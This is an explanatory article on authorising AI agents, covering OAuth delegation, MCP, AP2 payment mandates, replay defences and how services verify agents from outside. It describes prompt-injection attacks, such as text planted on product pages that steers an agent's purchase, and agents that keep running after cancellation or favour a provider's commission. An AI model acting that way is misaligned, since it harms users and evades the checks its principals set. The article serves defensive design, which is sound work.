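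Deville gives an example from the computer scientist Alan Karp. Alice asks Bob, a backup service with broad permissions, to copy file X to location Y. She then changes the destination to Z, which belongs to someone else. Bob has permission to write to Z and Alice doesn't, so the backup overwrites data she couldn't have changed herself. In Karp's solution, Alice gives Bob two narrow permissions, one to read X and one to write to Y, and Bob uses only those. She has no permission for Z to give him, so a request to copy X to Z fails.

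A token with both names can achieve the same result if the service checks both Alice's and Bob's permissions. A company can test for the problem by logging in as a junior employee and asking its agents for things that employee can't open. The test should include documents containing prompt injections, because a document has no permissions either. Zhou and Zhang argue more generally that a retrieved document can supply facts for a task but shouldn't be able to authorise anything.

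Checking both names doesn't prevent every misuse. Dmitri Zagidulin, who co-chairs the Decentralized Identity Foundation's working group on agents, points out in Deville's article that an agent can combine valid permissions from different sources. If one team lets an agent read customer records and another lets it post on the company website, the agent could publish the records. Each step would pass its own check, so the company also needs rules about where data may go.

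### When permissions outlast the reason for them

If Maria cancels her report at 10:03, the data agent might not receive the cancellation. Zhou and Zhang note that a sub-agent can carry on after its parent changes the plan. A saved copy of data can remain after the agent loses access to the original, and an agent that never received confirmation of a payment might pay again.

The authorisation server should therefore record which tokens came from which, so that cancelling the report agent's token also cancels any tokens derived from it. This is harder when two tasks share a sub-agent. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, VERA, that keeps a shared agent's access as long as at least one valid chain of authority leads to that agent.

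However, cancelling a token may not take effect immediately. Many services check a token's signature and expiry time without contacting the server that issued it, so they will accept a cancelled token until it expires. Short expiry times limit this delay. The chart agent's token would stop working at 10:05 at the latest, two minutes after Maria cancelled. Log entries dated after the parent task ended are a clear sign that its sub-agents kept running.

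A related mistake is to check permissions only when a task begins. For example, an agent may prepare a report for a client and queue the email. If a manager withdraws approval or the client's contact changes before the email goes out, the agent shouldn't send it, even though the permission was valid when the task began. If the log shows one permission check followed by hundreds of actions, the company probably has this problem.

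*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026), a paper from Huawei, gives the example of an employee who lets an agent read her mailbox only while the agent is inside the corporate network. An ordinary token can't enforce this condition by itself because its contents are fixed once the server issues it, so the service must check the condition at each request. For actions that are hard to undo, it should check again just before the action takes effect.

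### What the Model Context Protocol covers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common way to connect agents to tools and data. Its authorisation rules are based on OAuth. The agent's software requests a token on the user's behalf, and the tool's server checks it before doing anything. Under the November 2025 version of the protocol, a server must reject tokens meant for other services and must not forward the tokens it receives to other services. Without these rules, a calendar tool could take a token from Maria's agent and try it on the payroll system.

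Authorisation is optional in MCP, and the rules for it apply only to connections over HTTP. A tool that runs on the same computer as the agent usually takes its credentials from that computer instead. Those credentials may be the user's own, in which case the agent is again impersonating the user.

The rules also cover only one connection at a time. According to O'Reilly's article, they don't specify what happens when an agent with a token gives part of its task to a second agent, which starts a third. The later agents often reuse the original token, which gives them too much access, or work without one, which leaves no record. A company can fix this by adding token exchange at each hand-over, but MCP doesn't do it automatically.

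Zhou and Zhang add that MCP's permissions are coarse. A permission to read files may apply to the quarterly report and the board minutes alike, so the tool or a separate policy system has to set finer limits. MCP also lets a server request more information from the user during a task. This is useful when an instruction is unclear, but a malicious server could use it to request a password. NIST notes that the protocol includes a warning against using this feature for sensitive information.

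### Are existing standards enough?

NIST thinks organisations should build on the identity standards they already have. Its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026), proposes a project to show how OAuth, SPIFFE and similar standards can work for agents. According to the August post, the main reason is that shared passwords, permanent keys and overly broad access have troubled security teams for decades, and agents make these mistakes more damaging. An organisation that hasn't fixed them would gain little from a new protocol.

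NIST also argues that extensions can fill many of the gaps. For example, Rich Authorization Requests let an agent ask for permission to pay a single $340 invoice rather than to make payments in general. Another proposal, Transaction Tokens, would carry the details of a request along a chain of agents and services. But Booth and colleagues at NIST list as open questions how to delegate authority to an agent, and how to give it the fewest permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

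Deville argues that OAuth suits people who approve a few long-lasting connections, but will fail with huge numbers of short-lived agents that call one another. An agent that exists for 15 minutes must either borrow broad access from its user or get someone to approve it individually. Deville proposes giving each agent a decentralised identifier and signed credentials that grant narrow permissions. The agent can use cryptographic keys to prove that it controls the identifier, without relying on a single provider.

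In Deville's example, an agent books a rental car to match a flight, then has to cancel the booking when the flight becomes unavailable. Nobody could have given the agent permission in advance to cancel that particular booking, because it didn't exist yet, and permission to cancel any booking would be too broad. Under Deville's proposal, the rental service issues the agent a credential that is valid until pickup and only allows it to cancel booking CAR-123.

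The original OAuth standard has no concept of delegation chains, but RFC 8693 does, in its nested "act" fields, so Deville overstates the case in writing that "OAuth has no concept of delegation chains". RFC 8693 records chains better than it controls them. Inside one company, though, OAuth's extensions could also let the booking system grant permission to cancel a single booking. Deville's credentials are more useful when the two sides don't share an authorisation server, and Deville accepts that organisations can keep OAuth for their internal systems.

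Ibrahim and Li raise a stronger objection for internal use, arguing that agents can come up with actions nobody listed when issuing the token, and that nested tokens are cumbersome and can't adapt once issued. They propose storing each delegation as a link in a graph of users, agents and resources, with conditions attached. At each request, the system checks whether a valid path still connects the agent to the resource, so removing a link can withdraw authority. An agent gets access only if both the graph and the company's existing access rules allow it. Ibrahim and Li support the design with formal proofs and measurements of how much it slows down large synthetic systems. These are useful evidence about correctness and speed, but not about whether the design prevents incidents in real companies.

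*Identity Management for Agentic AI*, South's October 2025 paper for the OpenID Foundation, takes a middle position. The foundation maintains OpenID Connect, a widely used sign-in standard built on OAuth. The paper describes what existing standards can do for today's agents, then the problems that more autonomous agents will raise. Two of its use cases are hard even inside one company.

An agent may need to keep working after its user has logged off. If Maria asks an agent for a report that takes three days to produce, a token that lasts 15 minutes isn't enough, so the agent needs a way to renew its authority without her. The company also has to decide what happens if she changes jobs on the second day. The safest answer is to check at every renewal that she still has the permissions she delegated.

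An agent may also act for several people at once. The "sub" field normally identifies one person, but a team might share an agent in a group chat. If five colleagues can read its replies and only two may see salaries, the agent should use only information that all five may see. This will sometimes frustrate the two with access, but they can ask again in private.

A company that runs its own authorisation server can use existing standards to give agents separate identities, name both the agent and the user on each request, and limit a short chain of delegation. It will need additional software to track shared budgets, cancel whole chains and check conditions as they change. This software can be added to the company's existing identity system, so it has little reason to wait for a new standard before ending shared logins.

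### NIST's work since August 2026

In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens, which were still a draft when the August post came out. NIST produced them with CISA, and they cover how federal agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens (Jadhav, 2026, *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*). They matter for agents because a stolen token can undo even a carefully designed chain of permissions.

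On 27 October NIST published the second post in its series on agent identity, Booth (2026), in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. The August post had said that the next one would set out principles for durable agent design. NIST has also released a summary of the comments on its concept paper and opened an online resource hub, according to its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page now uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the concept paper used "AI".)

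The concept paper received more than 600 formal responses, according to the announcement of a November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). NIST plans to follow it with a project that demonstrates identification, authentication and authorisation for agents, but the project page still lists a draft project description as a future step. Companies don't yet have an example system to copy, though the eventual practice guide is meant to include some that NIST has built in its laboratories from commercial products.

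NIST's work here isn't binding, though the law firm Pillsbury notes that its frameworks often influence what regulators expect and what buyers require from suppliers. Booth and colleagues also limit the project's initial scope to agents inside enterprises, where the organisation can see and control them, and leave agents from untrusted outside sources for possible later work.

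## Authorising an agent to represent a person or a company

When Maria's report agent asks for invoices, the invoice service can rely on her company's authorisation server to establish who she is and what the agent may do. An outside supplier has no access to that server, so an agent that deals with outsiders must carry evidence of its authority.

Suppose Tom, the operations director of a café chain, sends an agent to compare suppliers of espresso machines, negotiate a price and order up to $20,000 worth. Before accepting the order, a supplier has to confirm that the chain exists, that Tom is allowed to spend its money, and that he authorised this agent to make this purchase.

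### What a mandate must state

| Question | Tom's mandate | What could go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it? | Tom, as operations director, for the café chain | The supplier can't tell whether Tom or the company is buying |
| To which agent? | The purchasing agent, identified by its public key | Anyone who copies the mandate can use it |
| For which actions? | Negotiating for and ordering espresso machines from three named suppliers | The agent could sign a five-year service contract |
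| Up to what amount? | US$20,000 in total, including tax and delivery | The agent could place three orders of $20,000 each |
| Until when? | 5 pm on 18 December 2026 | The agent could order machines after Tom has bought some elsewhere |
| How can Tom withdraw it? | Through a status service that suppliers check before accepting an order | A supplier could accept an order after Tom has changed his mind |

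The public key lets a supplier check the agent's signatures. As with DPoP, a thief who copies the mandate can't use it without the matching secret key.

Tom can't grant more authority than he has. If the café chain lets him spend only up to $15,000 without a second signature, his signature alone can't support a $20,000 mandate. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol from the identity company ChainIT that adds two entries to the list. One specifies when a person must approve a transaction, and the other specifies whether the agent may pass its authority to another agent.

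### A credential that outsiders can check

The basic design dates from January 2025, when South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, proposed extending the sign-in systems that websites already use. Their design has three tokens:

1. Tom signs in to an OpenID provider, such as Google or his employer's login system, and receives an ID token that identifies him.
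2. He registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own ID token, which can also describe its abilities and limitations.
3. Tom signs a delegation token, which sets out what the agent may do and when the permission expires. It can also give an address where others can check whether he has withdrawn it.

The delegation token also contains a hash of each ID token. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document, and in practice any change to the document produces a different one. If someone substitutes another agent's ID token, the hashes won't match. The user signs the delegation token, whereas in the token exchange that Maria's company used, the company's server signed the new token. Any service that trusts the OpenID provider can check the delegation token.

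South and colleagues use a medical example to show why an agent's limitations matter. A doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with ordinary credentials, so the portal treats it as a doctor. The agent can read text but can't watch video, so it recommends a diagnosis without using a specialist's video assessment. If the agent's ID token had listed this limitation, the portal could have sent the video to a person for review.

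The design also reduces privacy, because the OpenID provider can see which services the agent visits. South and colleagues discuss an alternative in which the user holds signed credentials and shows each service only the necessary parts. This reveals less to a central provider, but developers would have to rebuild features that OpenID systems already have, such as renewing and withdrawing tokens. South and colleagues expect combining the two to be most practical.

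### What gets lost between a wish and a rule

Tom would probably give the agent an instruction such as "Get us reliable machines before Christmas from someone we can trust, and nothing too fancy" rather than a list of permissions, and ordinary software can't enforce an instruction like that.

South and colleagues suggest that a language model should turn a user's request into formal rules, which the user reviews and ordinary software then enforces. In their example, a user lets an agent read and write to directories about "projectAlpha" but not financial folders. The model writes rules that list the permitted directories and block one called "financials2023".

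That rule is easy to enforce, but it's narrower than the request. If someone creates a folder called "financials2024" inside a permitted directory, a rule that blocks only the old folder won't protect the new one. South and colleagues call this contextual drift.

Tom's request would lose something too:

| Tom's words | A rule that software can check | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|
| "Reliable machines" | One of four approved models | A better model that comes out next week |
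| "Before Christmas" | Delivery by 23 December | Whether anyone is free to install the machines |
| "Someone we can trust" | One of three named suppliers | A supplier whose service has recently got worse |
| "Nothing too fancy" | At most $5,000 per machine | A cheap machine with features nobody needs |

South and colleagues recommend relying mainly on rules about resources, such as files, databases and websites, because software can list these resources and check access to them. Rules about tasks are harder to write, since "draft a financial report" could involve almost anything. With resource rules, an agent manipulated by a prompt injection still can't open files outside its permissions, but it can misuse the files it is allowed to open.

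Human review catches only some translation errors. A long list of rules is tiring to read, and a user who gets too many approval requests may start accepting them without looking. An attacker could also use prompt injection to make the model write rules that allow too much. South and colleagues leave testing such translations to future work. Tom might find mistakes more easily if the approval screen gave examples of what the rules allow, such as buying four $5,000 machines from the supplier he likes least.

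### How Google's payment protocol ties a mandate to a purchase

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as an open standard for purchases by agents. In April 2026 Google released version 0.2, which lets agents buy things while the user is away, and gave the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops open sign-in standards.

AP2's current specification, *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, separates what the user is buying from how they pay for it. A checkout mandate shows the merchant that the agent may buy the items, and a payment mandate shows the companies handling the payment that the agent may pay for them. Both come in an open form, which sets limits before the agent has chosen anything, and a closed form, which authorises one specific purchase.

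| Mandate | What it authorises | Who signs it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open checkout | Acceptable items and merchants | The user, or the agent's provider after the user approves | Merchant |
| Open payment | Limits on the amount, payee and payment method | The user, or the agent's provider after the user approves | Credential provider and, where relevant, card network |
| Closed checkout | One exact basket | As above if the user is present, otherwise the agent | Merchant |
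| Closed payment | One exact payment | As above if the user is present, otherwise the agent | Credential provider, card network and merchant's payment processor |

The credential provider is the company that holds the user's payment details, such as a digital wallet.

In a worked example in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, a user wants a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers. The open mandates allow one pair from one merchant for at most $200, and they expire after an hour. If the user isn't there when the sneakers go on sale, the purchase works like this:

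1. The agent drafts the open mandates, which include its public key. A "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary code without a language model, shows them to the user. The user approves them, for example with a fingerprint, and leaves.
2. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the merchant signs a checkout document listing the item and the price.
3. The agent puts a hash of the signed checkout into both closed mandates and signs them with its secret key.
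4. The credential provider checks the open and closed payment mandates, then releases a payment token.
5. The merchant checks the open and closed checkout mandates and takes the payment through its processor.
6. The merchant and the processor return signed receipts.

If the merchant raises the price to $219 after step 3, the checkout's hash changes and neither closed mandate matches it. Each closed mandate also contains a hash of its open mandate, so nobody can pair it with a more permissive one. When the user is present, open mandates are unnecessary because the user sees the $199 checkout and approves it directly.

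AP2 has two ways to establish that the user approved a mandate. In one, an outside issuer, such as a bank, gives the user a digital credential, which the trusted surface uses to sign the mandate. In the other, the company that provides the agent shows the user the mandate and signs it with its own key. The second way is simpler to set up, but every merchant has to decide which agent providers to trust.

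Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, describes the mandates as a durable record of consent. They are better evidence than a chat transcript, but they record only what the rules can express. One of AP2's examples is a request for two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000. The protocol has rules for amounts, merchants and items, but none for "close to the main stage". The agent could list acceptable seats if the venue has published them. Developers can also define new kinds of rule, but a merchant's software must reject any rule it doesn't recognise, and the user may then have to approve the purchase themselves.

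Amounts in AP2 are easy to misread. The *Payment Mandate* gives amounts in cents, so a $199 payment appears as 19900. The maximum amount is also defined as a whole number of cents, but the example beside it is 100.50, which looks like dollars. The example of a total budget is 1000.00, with no unit given. A program that read a limit of 20,000 cents as dollars would raise the limit from $200 to $20,000.

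Withdrawing a mandate is another weak point. AP2 recommends short expiry times and recommends that the shopping agent let users manage their active mandates. But its mandate fields include only an expiry time, with no address where a merchant could check whether a mandate has been withdrawn. If Tom cancels a mandate in the agent's app, he is relying on that app to stop using it.

Aviv, Gandh and colleagues (2026) found a more basic limitation in *Beyond the Mandate*. AP2 protects a mandate after someone signs it, but not the product pages and messages that shaped it. An attacker could plant text on a product page that makes the agent choose the wrong item, and every later signature would still be valid. They catalogued 48 threats to version 0.2, rated eight as high-risk in at least one type of system, and covered all eight with five demonstration attacks. They found no complete public deployment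 to test, so they built their own. Their results therefore show what attackers could do, but not how often attacks succeed in practice.

AP2's documentation assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection and treats every agent as a potential attacker. The protocol's spending limits are meant to contain the damage when an agent makes a bad choice.

### Using the same mandate twice

Agents often repeat a request when they don't receive an answer. If an agent sends a $340 payment and the connection fails, it may send the payment again. Both copies have a valid signature, so a shop that checks only the signature and expiry time could charge the customer twice.

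eBay researchers Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied this weakness in AP2's first version in *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*. They found that the specification didn't require merchants or payment companies to reject a mandate that had already been used, so an attacker who found a mandate in a company's debugging logs could reuse it before it expired. They also found that someone could redirect a mandate meant for one merchant to another, particularly where both used the same payment processor.

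Their repair puts a verifier between the agent and the merchant, and it makes two additional checks. To stop redirection, the verifier computes a hash from the details of the request:

H = SHA256(task ∥ agent ∥ merchant ∥ scope)

SHA256 is a standard hash function, and ∥ means joining the entries. If H differs from the hash in the signed mandate, the verifier rejects the request.

Each mandate also contains a nonce, a single-use number, to prevent repeats. The verifier looks up the nonce and records it in a single step, so two copies that arrive together can't both pass. The verifier doesn't have to keep every nonce forever. A mandate created at time *t* and valid for a period Δt expires at *t* + Δt. If it is used at a later time *u*, the verifier keeps the nonce until *u* + Δt, which is after the mandate expires.

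In simulations, the verifier stopped all the attacks and took about 3.8 milliseconds per request at 10,000 transactions per second. A baseline that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none, but it couldn't have done better because it had no check for either attack. The merchant was also simulated. The results still show that the two checks deal with different attacks and that neither slows payments much.

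Aviv and colleagues write that version 0.2 fixes some of these problems. For instance, each closed mandate now belongs to one merchant-signed checkout. But AP2 still relies partly on the shopping agent not to sign overlapping purchases under one open mandate. Payment companies may reject overlaps, but don't have to. It is odd to rely on the agent for the main safeguard when the documentation treats it as a potential attacker. The documentation suggests that ordinary code should control the agent's signing key, which helps if the agent's provider builds it properly.

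Single-use mandates can also lead to duplicate payments. If a payment goes through but the agent never receives the receipt, it may request a new mandate and pay again. Blackburn and colleagues recommend that the agent treat the result as unknown and check with the payment system whether the payment went through before sending anything else.

### What Mastercard Agent Pay does today

With Mastercard's Agent Pay, which is already in use in Australia, the agent pays with a token in place of the card number. Because the bank can see that an agent made the payment, it could look for unusual behaviour by agents or investigate a disputed charge.

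A bank that knows an agent paid still doesn't know what the cardholder asked for. If a customer wanted one pair of shoes and the agent bought two, the bank would also need a record of the request. The FIDO Alliance (2026) announced in April that it would develop standards for agents' purchases, starting from AP2 and a Mastercard proposal called Verifiable Intent. Merchants may eventually have one way to check mandates from different companies, but for now they can't assume that an agent able to pay also carries a detailed mandate.

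### Checking the company behind an agent

A shopper's bank already knows who the shopper is, but a supplier that receives an order from another company's agent may know nothing about the company or the person who sent the agent.

A company can show that it exists with its legal entity identifier (LEI), a 20-character code in a public register that the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF) oversees. But anyone can copy the café chain's code from the register, so GLEIF has developed a digitally signed version, the verifiable LEI. GLEIF authorises issuers, which check a company and sign its credential. Other credentials link named people to their roles in the company.

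A supplier could follow the signatures from GLEIF to the issuer, then to the café chain, to Tom and to his agent. If the issuer withdraws the company's credential, or Tom loses his role, the chain of signatures is no longer valid. *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* (McConvey, 2026) reports that GLEIF presents this kind of identity as a critical layer for payments by agents.

A valid identifier doesn't show that a company is honest or can pay its bills. The supplier also can't tell from Tom's title, "operations director", whether he may spend $20,000 on espresso machines.

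ChainIT's protocol is meant to fill this second gap. The company keeps a versioned record of who may act for it, for what purpose and up to what limit. Tom's mandate refers to that record, so a supplier can trace the agent's authority to a rule the company has approved. The mandate proves only what Tom granted at the time, and companies change their rules, so software has to check whether the authority is still valid when the agent uses it.

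Before a payment, the protocol creates a hash of the exact transaction, including the payee, the amount and the destination account. It issues a single-use credential for that transaction only if all the conditions are met, such as valid authority, sufficient budget and any required human approval. If someone changes the supplier's bank account after Tom approves an invoice, the hash changes and the payment needs a new approval. The language model can propose a payment, but it never has unrestricted access to the account and doesn't make the final decision.

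Blackburn and colleagues are ChainIT executives describing their own product, and they present a design without customer results. Existing payment systems don't generally accept ChainIT's credentials, so the protocol needs a connection to each one. A supplier also has to trust ChainIT's signing keys and status services. But the general principles don't depend on ChainIT, as two problems with Tom's spending limit show.

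### When Tom cuts the limit during a negotiation

At 9:00 the agent checks Tom's mandate, finds a limit of $20,000, and starts negotiating with a supplier. At 10:30 Tom learns that one of the cafés is closing, so he cuts the limit to $10,000. The agent doesn't check again, and at 11:00 it agrees to buy machines for $14,000.

To reduce the agent's limit from the $20,000 he originally granted to $10,000, Tom has to withdraw the old mandate or record the change somewhere the supplier will look. Signing a second mandate for $10,000 isn't enough, because the agent could still show the supplier the first one, which has a valid signature and hasn't expired.

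The agent should check the limit again before making any offer the supplier could accept, and the supplier should check it before accepting an order. A later section covers the legal question of whether the $14,000 deal would bind the café chain anyway.

A supplier might save time by using a recent copy of the mandate's status instead of requesting a new one. Blackburn and colleagues allow this if

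current time − time of the status copy ≤ maximum permitted age.

Suppose the supplier's copy is from 10:15, so at 11:00 it is 45 minutes old. If the maximum age is an hour, the supplier accepts the order because its copy still shows $20,000. If the maximum is 15 minutes, it has to request a new copy and discovers the $10,000 limit. Even with a 15-minute maximum, the supplier could miss a change that Tom made five minutes earlier, so Blackburn and colleagues require a live check for high-risk payments, such as large ones or those to a new payee.

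### When two purchases each fit within the limit

Now suppose Tom's limit is $10,000 in total. His agent orders a $6,000 machine from each of two suppliers at the same moment. Each supplier checks how much the agent has already spent and sees $0. Each order is within the limit, so both suppliers accept, and the café chain has spent $12,000.

Checking more recent information wouldn't help, because $0 was correct when both suppliers asked. The solution is to reserve the money before approving either order. If *S* is the amount already spent, *R* is the amount reserved for other orders and *L* is the limit, a new order for *x* can go ahead only if

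S + R + x ≤ L.

The first order passes because 0 + 0 + 6,000 ≤ 10,000, and the system immediately reserves $6,000. The second fails because 0 + 6,000 + 6,000 = 12,000, which is more than 10,000. As with shared budgets inside one company, the check works only if the system decides on orders one at a time.

AP2's budget rule could let an agent overspend when two payments arrive together. The rule compares each new payment with the total of previous ones and adds it to that total "after approval", so both payments could pass before either is added. AP2 forbids agents from signing overlapping purchases, which should prevent this, but the budget should be enforced even if an agent breaks that rule.

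One system, such as the café chain's authorisation service or its card issuer, has to keep the total, because the two suppliers can't see each other's orders. That system also has to decide when to release a reservation. If the first supplier cancels, the $6,000 should be available to Tom's agent again. If the connection fails and nobody knows whether the payment went through, releasing the money too early could allow the same overspending. Keeping it reserved might stop the agent from buying a machine that the cafés need, but that is usually easier to fix than an extra $6,000 purchase.

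### When the agent's supplier profits from its choices

An agent can pass all these checks and still serve someone else's interests. Suppose two suppliers offer equally good machines, one for $17,000 and the other for $19,500. The more expensive supplier pays a 5% commission to the company that provides Tom's agent. If the agent recommends that supplier, Tom pays $2,500 more so that the provider can earn $975. The order still passes the checks, because it is within Tom's $20,000 limit and every signature is valid.

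AP2 allows a single company to provide the agent, the approval screen and the user's payment credentials, and that company could also sign the mandates for the user. In a dispute, much of the evidence about what the user wanted could then come from the company that profited from the purchase. Using a separate bank or wallet for approval gives the user some protection, but not much if the agent never mentioned a cheaper product.

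Companies in a similar position have favoured their own services before. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for displaying its own shopping service more prominently than rivals in search results, and the EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. This doesn't show that today's shopping agents do the same. But search engine users can scroll down to other results, whereas an agent may present only one option or buy it without asking.

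Aviv and colleagues describe earlier research by Debi and colleagues, in which malicious content changed how an AP2-style agent ranked products despite the signed mandates. A provider with a financial interest could change the rankings more easily than an outside attacker, because it controls the agent's instructions.

In the US, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law, states that human agents must act loyally for their principal and can't take a material benefit from the other side of a transaction without the principal's consent. Applying this standard to AI agents would require providers to disclose commissions and get the user's agreement before accepting them. Mateescu's condition that users should be able to reconstruct what an agent did and why would go further. In this case, the agent would have to keep a record of the offers it rejected, including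 their prices.

Providers reply that they can earn money from sellers without letting it affect recommendations. When OpenAI introduced purchases in ChatGPT in September 2025, it said merchants would pay a fee on each completed purchase but that the fee wouldn't influence product results. It also said that ChatGPT would consider whether a merchant had enabled OpenAI's checkout when ranking sellers of the same product. There may be a good reason for this, since buying within the chat is easier for the user, but OpenAI also earns its fee through that checkout.

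Google's documentation offers a different defence: a mandate's limits cap the loss even if the agent chooses badly. Tom's $20,000 limit does prevent a disaster, but the agent could stay within it and still pay more than the $17,000 he would like to pay.

Disclosing commissions probably won't solve the problem alone, because people who delegate their shopping are unlikely to read a disclosure for every purchase. A company can test an agent by giving it purchases for which staff already know the best offer. If the agent regularly picks a more expensive seller that pays the agent's provider, the company should find another agent or require approval for each choice of seller.

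## Checking an agent that arrives from outside

Tom's mandate is useful only if the supplier checks it. Most online services don't check anything like it, because they assume the person logged in to an account is the one making the request. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, explains what to do when that assumption fails.

Suppose Ruth receives $1,400 a month from a pension fund. She has moved to a new bank and asks her AI agent to give the fund her new account details. If the fund turns every agent away, Ruth has to make the change herself, which may be difficult for her. But if it accepts a false request, her pension goes to a thief.

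Loosemore doesn't claim that agents are already arriving in large numbers. Visits to US shopping sites from links in generative AI services grew 4,700% in the year to July 2025, but from a tiny base, and most came from people researching products. In one Dutch municipality, objections to property-tax valuations rose by 400% after a company launched an AI platform to file them, but those objections still came from people. The pension fund therefore has some time to prepare, though it can't know how much.

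### Three checks on every consequential request

Loosemore recommends three checks:

1. **Who sent this?** The fund checks the digital signature of the agent's operator, which is Loosemore's term for the company that runs the agent. An agent that declares itself but has no valid signature doesn't get in.
2. **What did the person allow?** The fund checks that Ruth's permission covers this exact action, and that it hasn't expired and she hasn't cancelled it.
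3. **Do our own limits permit it?** The fund applies its own caps and its own list of allowed actions. It also asks Ruth directly before it does anything unusual or irreversible.

If the request passes all three checks, the fund changes the details and sends Ruth a receipt. If it fails any of them, the fund refuses politely and gives a reason. Without a reason, an agent whose permission has expired may just keep trying instead of going back to Ruth for a new one.

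The second check depends on how specific Ruth's mandate is. If it lets the agent "manage my pension", almost any request will pass, but if it names the new account, the fund can compare the account numbers. The third check doesn't depend on Ruth's wording, so it still protects her when she has granted too much.

Payment companies have gone furthest in implementing the second check. Loosemore doesn't yet know whether their approach will work for benefits, health or housing, where a request is harder to reduce to an amount and a payee.

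### How an agent signs a request

Software has long identified itself to websites with a user-agent string, a line of text that names the browser or bot. Anyone can copy that text, so a service that relies on it will accept any program that uses a trusted name.

Web Bot Auth replaces the claim with a signature. Engineers from Cloudflare, which runs network infrastructure for many websites, and other companies brought it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) in 2025. It builds on an existing standard for signing web requests, HTTP Message Signatures (RFC 9421). In the 2025 drafts, it worked like this:

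1. The operator creates a secret key and publishes the matching public key at a standard location on its own website.
2. When the agent contacts the pension fund, the operator's software signs a short text. The text contains the fund's domain name, the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and a label that marks the sender as automated.
3. The agent sends the signature with its request, along with the address of the operator's website.
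4. The fund gets the public key from that website, or uses a saved copy. It rebuilds the text from the request it received and checks the signature against it.
5. If the signature is valid and hasn't expired, the fund decides whether to accept requests from this operator.

If someone copies the signature and uses it at a bank, the check fails because the bank's domain name isn't the one in the signed text. The operator can add a nonce to stop anyone from reusing the signature at the fund.

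In Ruth's case, the basic signature covers the fund's domain name but not the contents of the request, so the fund couldn't tell if a faulty or compromised system had changed the account number after the operator signed. The underlying standard lets the operator sign a hash of the contents too, and the fund should insist on this for any change to bank details.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol applies the same method to shopping. Visa developed it with Cloudflare and unveiled it in October 2025, according to an article on business identity, also titled *Know Your Agent*. In the version Visa published at the time, the label in the signature indicated whether the agent had come to browse or to pay. The merchant could look up the agent's key in a directory that Visa ran, and the agent could add signed data to help the merchant recognise the customer and take payment. Instead of assessing every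 operator itself, a small shop therefore has to trust Visa's decisions about which ones to list.

According to Loosemore, some agents running in cloud browsers were signing their requests by August 2026. In late 2026, engineers were still debating what a service should learn from such a signature. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) reports that identifying agents was a recurring theme at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. One open question was whether an identifier should refer to a program or to one running copy of it. If Ruth's agent creates a second agent to fill in the form, it isn't obvious which of them the fund needs to know about.

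### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the operator's secret key recently signed a request to this service. That is useful, because the fund can block an operator whose agents cause trouble, and an impostor can't borrow a well-known operator's name. But it leaves most of what the fund wants to know unanswered:

| What the fund wants to know | Does the signature show it? | What would help |
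|---|---|---|
| Which operator sent the request? | Yes, unless someone has stolen its key | |
| Did Ruth ask for this? | No | A permission that Ruth signed, or a direct question to her |
| Is the agent still following Ruth's instructions? | No | Limits on the action, and a direct question to Ruth |
| Does the operator behave well? | No | A contract with the operator, or evidence of its past conduct |

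A signature helps identify an agent's operator, but it doesn't show whether the agent or the operator can be trusted. If an agent reads a prompt injection and starts working for an attacker, its operator's software will still sign its requests. A dishonest operator can also register a domain name and publish a key in an afternoon, and its signatures will be just as valid as Google's.

### Agents inside the user's own browser

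Many agents won't present a signature. If Ruth's agent works inside her browser, it uses the session she opened when she logged in. The fund receives the same cookies, account name and device information as it would if she were clicking. Loosemore notes that agents inside phone apps, or built into a phone's operating system, can look equally ordinary.

Services can try to spot such agents by their behaviour, for example by how fast they fill in a form. Suppose a fund gets a million logins a year and attackers control 100 of them. It buys a detector that catches 90% of those sessions and wrongly flags only 1% of the others. The detector will catch 90 attackers and about 10,000 innocent customers, so fewer than one in 100 of the customers it flags will be a real problem. (These figures are illustrative.)

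A perfect detector of software wouldn't solve the problem either. It would flag Ruth's agent whether the agent was obeying her or an attacker, and it would let through a thief who typed in her password by hand. Blocking everything automated would also shut out customers who use an agent because a disability makes websites hard to navigate, one of the uses Flanagan mentions.

Loosemore advises treating a valid session as evidence that someone controls the account, and no longer as proof that a person performed the action. This would be a substantial change for many services, which now let anyone who is logged in do almost anything.

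### Limits that work without detection

A limit on an action doesn't depend on knowing who or what is asking. The pension fund could apply three kinds of limit to every change of bank details.

A cap limits the loss from a false request. A change of bank details has no amount to cap, but the fund can refuse to pay a lump sum to a new account for the first 30 days. A thief who gets past every other control might then receive a $1,400 monthly payment, but couldn't withdraw $60,000 of savings during that time.

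The fund can also ask Ruth for a fresh confirmation, but an agent in her browser can tick a box on the same page, and an agent with access to her email can click on a link. The fund should send the request to a device that Ruth registered earlier, show the full number of the new account, and require her fingerprint or face. A code sent by text message won't show that Ruth agreed if the agent also controls her phone.

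The fund could wait seven days before using the new account and tell Ruth about the change by post as well as on her phone. This protects her even if she approved the request without reading it, because she has time to notice the change. But a customer whose old account has already closed may need the money the next day, so the fund should let staff shorten the wait after checking the customer's identity in another way.

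The UK's Financial Conduct Authority said on 30 November that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, 2026, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*).

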